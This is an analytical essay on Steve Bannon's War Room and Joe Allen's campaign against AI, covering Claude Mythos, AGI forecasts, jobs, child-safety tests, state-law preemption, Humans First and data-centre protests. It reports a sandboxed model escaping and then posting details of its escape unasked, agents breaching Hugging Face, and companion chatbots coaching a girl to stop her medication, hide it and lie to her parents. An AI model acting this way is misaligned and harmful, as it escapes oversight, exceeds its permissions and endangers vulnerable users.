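Bannon's hostility to the AI labs is less philosophical than Allen's. In November 2025 he ridiculed the sector's leaders as "boy geniuses" who had never accomplished anything (Media Matters, *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector as "boy geniuses"*, 2025). He considered them totally incompetent outside a narrow area of technology, and complained that the country had bet its economy on them. His contempt is consistent with the fear of losing control of AI, since a powerful machine is more worrying in the hands of people who don't know what they are doing.

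He had made a partial exception for Anthropic the month before. The company has always advertised its concern with safety, and in early 2026 it fell out with Trump's Pentagon by asking for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government then shut Anthropic out of federal work. War Room, a pro-Trump show, covered the dispute.

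The dispute was still recent when Bannon and Allen discussed the war with Iran on 11 March, in War Room's *Episode 5206* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, had said in a video briefing that AI was cutting military planning from hours or longer to seconds. Allen thought this might be slightly exaggerated but took the point seriously. As he described it, the military pairs Claude with software from the data company Palantir, uses them to find and rank targets in surveillance data, and leaves the final decision to people. He said it is hard to see how a person could properly check the AI's proposals if that decision takes seconds.

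Bannon then said he had read that AI carried out a thousand attacks on the first day. Allen corrected him, though he had a campaign to promote. He said the report came from the Washington Post, whose journalists had written only that AI played a part in some of the thousand attacks. Allen said there was "no reason to believe" that AI had conducted all of them.

He was less exact about the rules. He told Bannon that official policy keeps a human in the loop, though the department decides for itself what that means. The Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each strike. This strengthens his worry, because a commander could comply while doing very little checking.

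### Claude Mythos

On 8 April Bannon brought Allen on to explain Claude Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was withholding from the public because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, including Microsoft and Nvidia, so they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Bannon called Mythos a threat to Americans a hundred times more imminent than Iran's nuclear programme. In War Room's *Episode 5284* (2026), Allen described it as "the ultimate cyber weapon" and said its importance could not be overstated.

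Allen slightly overstated Anthropic's report of flaws in every major operating system and browser, saying they were in basically every one in existence. He also described Mythos as ostensibly far more powerful than any cyber weapon the American government had or could produce. Nobody outside the government could know that, because its best tools are secret.

Allen was right that Anthropic had not set out to train Mythos to hack. Its skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, because a model that reads code very well can also find the flaws in it. This is the problem with Tegmark's distinction, since a company trying to make a better programming tool also made a weapon. Bannon went further and told listeners that Mythos had taught itself to attack and "continues to work to perfect" the ability. But the abilities of a model like Mythos come from its training by Anthropic,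 and it does not keep improving itself between training runs.

Bannon then asked whether the creators had lost control. Allen answered that they could switch Mythos off and limit its connections to the outside world, but that nobody had complete control over it once it was running. A few minutes later, after the commercial break, Bannon left out that qualification and told the audience that Anthropic was "telling you they can't control this". He also wondered, without offering evidence, whether talk of super weapons in the Iran war might have something to do with Mythos.

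Allen's best story was about an Anthropic researcher who was eating a sandwich on a park bench when he got an email from a model that was supposed to be confined to a test environment. Allen took this as a sign of an "internal drive" to break out. He didn't mention that, according to Anthropic, the testers had told the model to try to escape and to message the researcher if it succeeded. The email therefore shows a worrying ability, but it is weak evidence of what the model would do unprompted. The model then also posted details of its escape on obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do, and that would have supported Allen's claim better.

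His explanation of how Mythos became so capable was weaker still. He said it had 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, against one trillion for GPT-4, and compared parameters to the connections in a brain. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published those figures. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so by Allen's comparison Mythos would fall far short of a person. Size also doesn't determine capability on its own, because newer models regularly outperform larger, older ones.

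By this point Allen sounded much closer to Soares than he had in 2023, when he thought god-like AI was probably a sales pitch. He now spoke of a "non-human mind" with its own motives and intentions. But he proposed a milder response than Soares, who wants governments to stop the research. Allen said the situation was "not necessarily hopeless" and that an agency answerable to the public should inspect and monitor the companies. He suggested that this could perhaps be the Department of Energy, which has experience with nuclear security. The statement Bannon signed goes further than Allen's proposal and would ban the most advanced form of the technology.

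Allen also gave Anthropic some credit for holding Mythos back, but stressed that he opposed basically everything the company was trying to do. Anthropic did not restrict models of this class for long. On 9 June it released one, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

### Forecasts and their dates

In these broadcasts, neither Allen nor Bannon gave his own predicted date for superintelligence or AGI. On 11 March Bannon said that three of the four leading labs were signalling AGI "by the fall", and he used this to argue that "the hour is late".

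When he asked Allen how late, Allen turned to a definition of AGI from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that also had a role in Humans First. The producers could not find his chart, then showed the wrong one. The chart he wanted was probably from *A Definition of AGI* (2025), in which Hendrycks and colleagues score models on ten kinds of mental ability, where 100% represents a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Allen listed memory retrieval among the abilities that had improved dramatically, but its score had not improved, and both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

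He was more cautious about where the trend leads. He said all the labs want to copy every human capability and then replace every person economically, but that they might not succeed. OpenAI's charter partly supports his claim about what the labs want. It defines AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", which falls short of replacing every person.

Autumn 2026 is almost over, and whether the labs' forecast came true depends on the definition of AGI. Allen says Mythos already matched the best human hackers in April, but AGI requires much more than hacking. On the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues use, a model that hacked very well but could not store new long-term memories would still fall short of a well-educated adult.

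Miller told the conference in 2025 that many AI leaders expected AGI within ten years and superintelligence soon after. He said his two toddlers could face dangerous systems by the time they finished high school.

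## Jobs, children, data centres and the call to act

In War Room's everyday case against AI, Bannon, Allen and their guests told listeners that AI would take their jobs and harm their children, and that the data centres behind it were coming to their towns. They then asked listeners to act. This case doesn't depend on seeing AI as a rival god or expecting it to escape human control. Its claims are easier to check than forecasts of superintelligence, and some of them hold up better.

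### Work and "algorithmic immigrants"

Bannon gave his most specific warning about jobs in May 2025, when he told reporters that entry-level administrative, managerial and technical jobs for people under 30 were going to be "eviscerated". Allen went much further in March 2026, when he claimed that the labs want to replace every person economically.

If employers cut their hiring of young people much more sharply in office jobs than in work AI can't yet do, that would support Bannon's warning, but it would not show that AI can replace everyone.

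War Room also hosted a conservative who distrusted the warnings. Wynton Hall of Breitbart News, the website Bannon once ran, argued on the show that fear of job loss helps the case for redistribution. People who expect machines to take all the work would presumably be more willing to accept an income from the state. Hall has a point about the politics, since Sam Altman has promoted a guaranteed income for years and helped pay for a large trial of one. But his argument is about who gains from the fear, which could be justified even if it helps the left.

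On 9 September 2026 Allen debated Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist and co-founder of Palantir, at an event for the new American right in Dallas. Trump was about to speak across town, and Allen borrowed Trump's favourite issue, immigration. He called the data centre an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants", and used some form of the phrase five times, according to Gizmodo's *The Far-Right Pivots to Hating ‘Algorithmic Immigrants’*. He said Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were training replacements for American workers. He called this "the greater replacement", a play on the "great replacement" conspiracy theory, which claims that elites bring in immigrants to displace white people.

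The comparison in one way understates the economic harm AI could do. Immigrants rent flats and buy groceries, which creates work for other people, and economists usually find that immigration has small effects on the wages of the native-born. An AI agent buys nothing for itself, though its owners may spend what they earn from it. The comparison also puts the blame in an odd place, because companies decide to replace their staff with software, whereas immigrants decide for themselves to move. Gizmodo cites a JPMorgan expert who told CNBC that wages have stagnated partly because employers can now use the threat of replacement against their staff.

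Lonsdale asked what Allen really had against data centres. Allen compared them to a mosque that people don't want in their neighbourhood because the worshippers "don't want the same future I do". He was asking the audience to extend a prejudice against Muslims to data centres, and he gave no separate reason to object to either.

Allen had better evidence for his claim that AI systems had already "broken out and invaded other companies". *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had breached the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that July. Allen's best argument was that if a company's employees whispered in a child's ear that he should kill himself, they would face charges, and that it should make no difference if the company used software instead.

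Lonsdale answered that AI belongs to an American tradition of growth through new technology, citing the railways, the Wright brothers' flights at Kitty Hawk and the 747. That tradition is real, and people did become much richer. But the railways are an awkward example to offer opponents of data centres, because railway companies often took land from owners who did not want to sell.

He also likened complaints about AI to "Black Lives Matter hysteria" and blamed "psyops from China", meaning covert propaganda. According to Smith, Allen replied that this claim rested partly on a report by the social network X about 200 accounts that few people had seen. Around then or later, OpenAI also described a cluster of Chinese accounts posting against data centres, according to *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*. Such accounts can exist without persuading many people, and OpenAI has an obvious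 interest in the story because it needs the data centres.

Smith thought Allen dominated the debate. Gizmodo's reporter, who was not in the room, judged from the applause that the crowd was evenly split at first and then shifted towards Allen. Allen told the right-wing crowd that the only solution was "big daddy gummint", which would be a surprising line for them to applaud.

### The parents' broadcast

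On 1 December 2025 War Room brought on parents whose children had died. Most of their cases concerned social media, and Bannon asked on air what they had to do with AI. The answer he got was about a test in which adults posing as children talked for 50 hours to chatbots on Character.AI, where users create characters for other people to talk to.

ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) describes the test, which the group ran with another campaign group, Heat Initiative. The researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15, opened an account for each, and picked ten bots that might appeal to each child. Every bot had at least 5,000 previous interactions with users. The researchers talked to each of the 50 bots for 15 minutes, giving the child's age within the first five. They dropped the bots that only echoed the user or gave dull replies, and held conversations of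 30 to 60 minutes with the remaining 26.

They counted 669 harmful replies, or about one every five minutes:

| Category | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

The rate is a poor guide to what an ordinary child would encounter. The researchers spent most of their time with the most talkative bots, and they sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves to see what would happen. They counted each reply separately, so one bad conversation could add dozens to the total. Their definitions are also broad, and count both "excessive praise" from an adult character and stroking a child's face in a story as grooming.

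Some of the conversations are damning however one counts them. A researcher posing as a 13-year-old girl told a bot playing Rey, the Star Wars heroine, that she was taking antidepressants. The bot asked whether she had ever tried skipping them, suggested that she stop, and coached her in hiding this from her parents. The researcher had not brought up stopping. Another bot, billed as an autism therapist, praised the same girl's plan to lie to her parents and visit a man she had met online.

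The test results are also a better answer to Bannon's question than the total is. When the researchers took a break, many of the bots sent messages urging them to come back. Social media companies also use notifications to bring people back, but their apps mostly show a child what other people have posted, while a companion bot can tell a lonely child that it misses her.

By the time of the broadcast, Character.AI had already changed its rules. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. *OpenAI, xAI, and MetaAI Must Restrict Minors from AI Chatbots*, from NCOSE, an American group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, called on Character.AI's competitors to follow. How much the change protects children depends on how well the company checks ages. During the test, ParentsTogether Action got a 12-year-old onto the platform by registering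 her as 13.

Age limits would not have helped Zane Shamblin, who was 23 when he killed himself in 2025 after talking to ChatGPT for hours. His mother spoke at a Humans First event in April 2026, and his parents are suing OpenAI. Their case is about AI, unlike most of those on the December broadcast.

### The fight over state laws

The December broadcast came during a fight over preemption, a federal measure to stop states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. War Room calls it "AI amnesty". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws. Bannon campaigned against the moratorium, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

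Many people could claim credit for a vote like that. Republican governors, state attorneys general from both parties, children's groups and nearly all Democrats had opposed the moratorium. The decisive move probably came the night before, when Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, withdrew from a compromise she had reached with the moratorium's supporters. Bannon's listeners may have helped change her mind, and Nashville's musicians, who had won a state law against AI imitations of their voices the year before, may have too.

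Republican leaders tried again that autumn, seeking to put preemption in the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December. War Room has a stronger claim to credit for this defeat than for the earlier one, because Bannon led the opposition among Trump's supporters, the group those leaders could least easily ignore. Even without that opposition, the leaders would have needed Democratic votes in the Senate.

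Trump then bypassed Congress by signing an executive order on 11 December. In it he told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened some states with the loss of broadband money. An executive order can't cancel a state law as an act of Congress can. Trump also asked for a federal law that would leave state child-safety rules alone, so the parents' cause did better than the rest of the campaign. The following March, Allen told Spitfire News that his support for Trump had nothing to do with the president's handling of AI.

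By May 2026 Bannon was asking for new federal rules as well as defending state ones. He and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter asking the president for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous AI systems before companies deploy them. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the prevailing view in the White House was against this, and that even officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval.

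The letter asks for less than the ban on superintelligence that Bannon had endorsed the previous October, and its proposal would be much easier to carry out. But a company would not need approval for a model that it was still testing or kept for its own use, and a model can do damage before it is released. The signatories did not get their way. Four days after they published the letter, Fortune reported in a headline on its *Steve Bannon* page that technology billionaires had convinced Trump to back off an executive order on AI.

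Bannon still trusted Trump to act on AI. On 15 September he followed Senator Bernie Sanders on stage at a Future of Life Institute conference in Washington and praised Sanders's summary of the risks. Sanders wanted Congress to act, but Bannon preferred an executive order because legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while", according to Shepard and Birnbaum. He was right about Congress, which was about to recess until after the elections. But the day before, Trump had dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new federal guardrails. An order would require his support, and the next president could quickly revoke it.

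### Humans First and its money

Humans First organised the May letter as a conservative group, but it did not start as one. In 2025 Allen met Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety, and by his account they began discussing a popular movement that summer. Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California in January 2026. The centre lent it money, which it was to repay from donations.

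The group launched in March as a nonpartisan body with two wings. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led the left wing, and Amy Kremer led the right. Kremer had been an early leader of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of 2009, and had helped to organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Brendan Steinhauser, another Tea Party veteran who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that he had recommended her to the centre's staff. At a town hall in a Manhattan church, organisers asked politicians to pledge not to take money from 11 AI companies and their large investors.

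The arrangement lasted about a month. In late March Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, publicly shared a hostile article about the group. In April the group became purely conservative, chaired by Kremer, and its left wing began to form a separate organisation. Kremer said that left and right talk to their supporters too differently to share a group. Allen, who had wanted to keep the two sides together, quit. "Even if nonpartisanship is a pipe dream," he told Transformer, "I've never been too shy about hitting the pipe."

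Critics on the right say Humans First is a front for effective altruists, whose movement looks for the most effective ways of doing good and funds much AI-risk work. Jordan Schachtel argues this at length in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. The centre's employees founded the group, and the centre had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's grant-maker. Schachtel concludes that Humans First is "astroturf", a fake grassroots movement, built to sell censorship to conservatives.

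Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that Moskovitz had not given to the centre for several years, that the group was already separate when she joined, and that "we have not taken any money from him". Even if all of this is true, it does not account for the centre's loan. Kremer has acknowledged that Humans First had not repaid it but would not say how large it was, so outsiders cannot tell whether the centre covered a few months' rent or nearly all of the group's costs.

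Schachtel is therefore right about where the group came from, though one of its organisers openly told Spitfire News in March that the centre had incubated it. The conclusions he draws from this are much less convincing. Allen had been attacking AI on War Room for about four years before he met Zhang and Hendrycks, and Schachtel concedes that the founders "harvested" conservative views rather than creating them. The censorship charge also doesn't fit the May letter, which is about bioweapons, attacks on infrastructure and financial manipulation.

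Most of the people arguing about this have a stake in it. Schachtel advises Innovation Council Action, and Transformer groups him with the accelerationists. Andreessen invests in AI companies. Transformer, whose history of the group is the fullest and is fairly sympathetic, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. The Trump administration also attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Critics quoted in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) called this a distraction from growing public concern.

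The accusations also contradict each other. Andreessen amplified a thread that called Humans First a socialist group opposed to the immigration police, according to The New Republic's *IT’S A GOOD THING*. Spitfire News wrote that MAGA Republicans had quietly orchestrated Humans First to rally New York leftists. The group had deliberately recruited from both sides in March, so each accuser could find some evidence.

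### Data centres and who gets the credit

War Room took up data centres earlier than most national right-wing media. In one 2025 segment, a speaker called them "weapons labs" that were "being turned onto the population". Some data centres do run military and surveillance software, but the people who live beside them mostly complain about electricity bills, water and noise.

Many of those people organised without Bannon. By December 2025 residents of Virginia, Indiana, Ohio and Pennsylvania were fighting data centres, often successfully, and Fortune (2025) reported that the issue had helped Democrats win elections in Virginia and Georgia in November. Local environmental groups had started much of the resistance, and few of their members are likely to get their political views from War Room.

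Humans First joined them in the summer. Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) reports that in June the group planned rallies in at least 13 places for 18 July. In the end, there were events in nearly 150 counties. Berrien complained in *Fake MAGA?* that the group was using a leftist network to organise them. Humans First says on its campaign page, *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked*, that it does not support a national moratorium. It objects mainly to secret deals made without residents' consent.

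Transformer's reporter found more than 30 people at one of the July protests, held in wildfire smoke and heavy rain in Kenilworth, New Jersey. They included Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties. Hardly any of those interviewed knew much about Humans First beyond its name. Renee Spaziani, who helped to organise the protest, learned only that day that Kremer had been involved in January 6. Humans First had supplied a date and some publicity for a campaign that already existed.

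The group then sent a bus through states with close midterm races, a tactic Kremer knew from the Tea Party. Talcott (2026), in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, expected the tour to cause problems for Republican candidates there. War Room's circle probably made the most difference here, because a Republican politician could dismiss an environmentalist's objection to a data centre more easily than one from the organiser of Women for Trump.

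### What the polls can show

Polls show that Republicans worry about AI, but they are weak evidence that War Room caused that worry. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Kremer cites another poll, by the AI Policy Institute, in which 77% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats wanted guardrails. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, but its result is consistent with Pew's.

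Concern about AI grew faster among Democrats, very few of whom watch Bannon, than among Republicans. In November 2021, in Allen's first year on the programme, Pew found that 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Over the next four years the Republican figure rose by 5 points and the Democratic one by 20. If the show had moved Republican opinion a great deal, one would expect concern to have grown faster among Republicans.

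That doesn't prove the show had no effect. Without the show, Republican concern might have fallen once a Republican president embraced the industry, and regular listeners are too small a share of Republicans to move a national poll much. Conservatives also heard warnings from other sources. A writer for TheBlaze points out that he and the broadcaster Glenn Beck warned conservatives about automation and jobs in a 2023 book.

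The audience may also influence the host. A journalist who interviewed Bannon at length for The Atlantic said on Washington Week with The Atlantic that Bannon regards AI as "100 percent populist fodder because people are so angry", which suggests that he is channelling anger that already existed.

A better test would survey the same people about AI repeatedly over a year or two, including some regular listeners. Since Bannon treats his audience as a workforce, congressional offices' phone logs might be even more useful. A jump in calls about "AI amnesty" in the hours after a broadcast would be hard to attribute to anything else, because hardly anyone outside War Room's circle uses the phrase.
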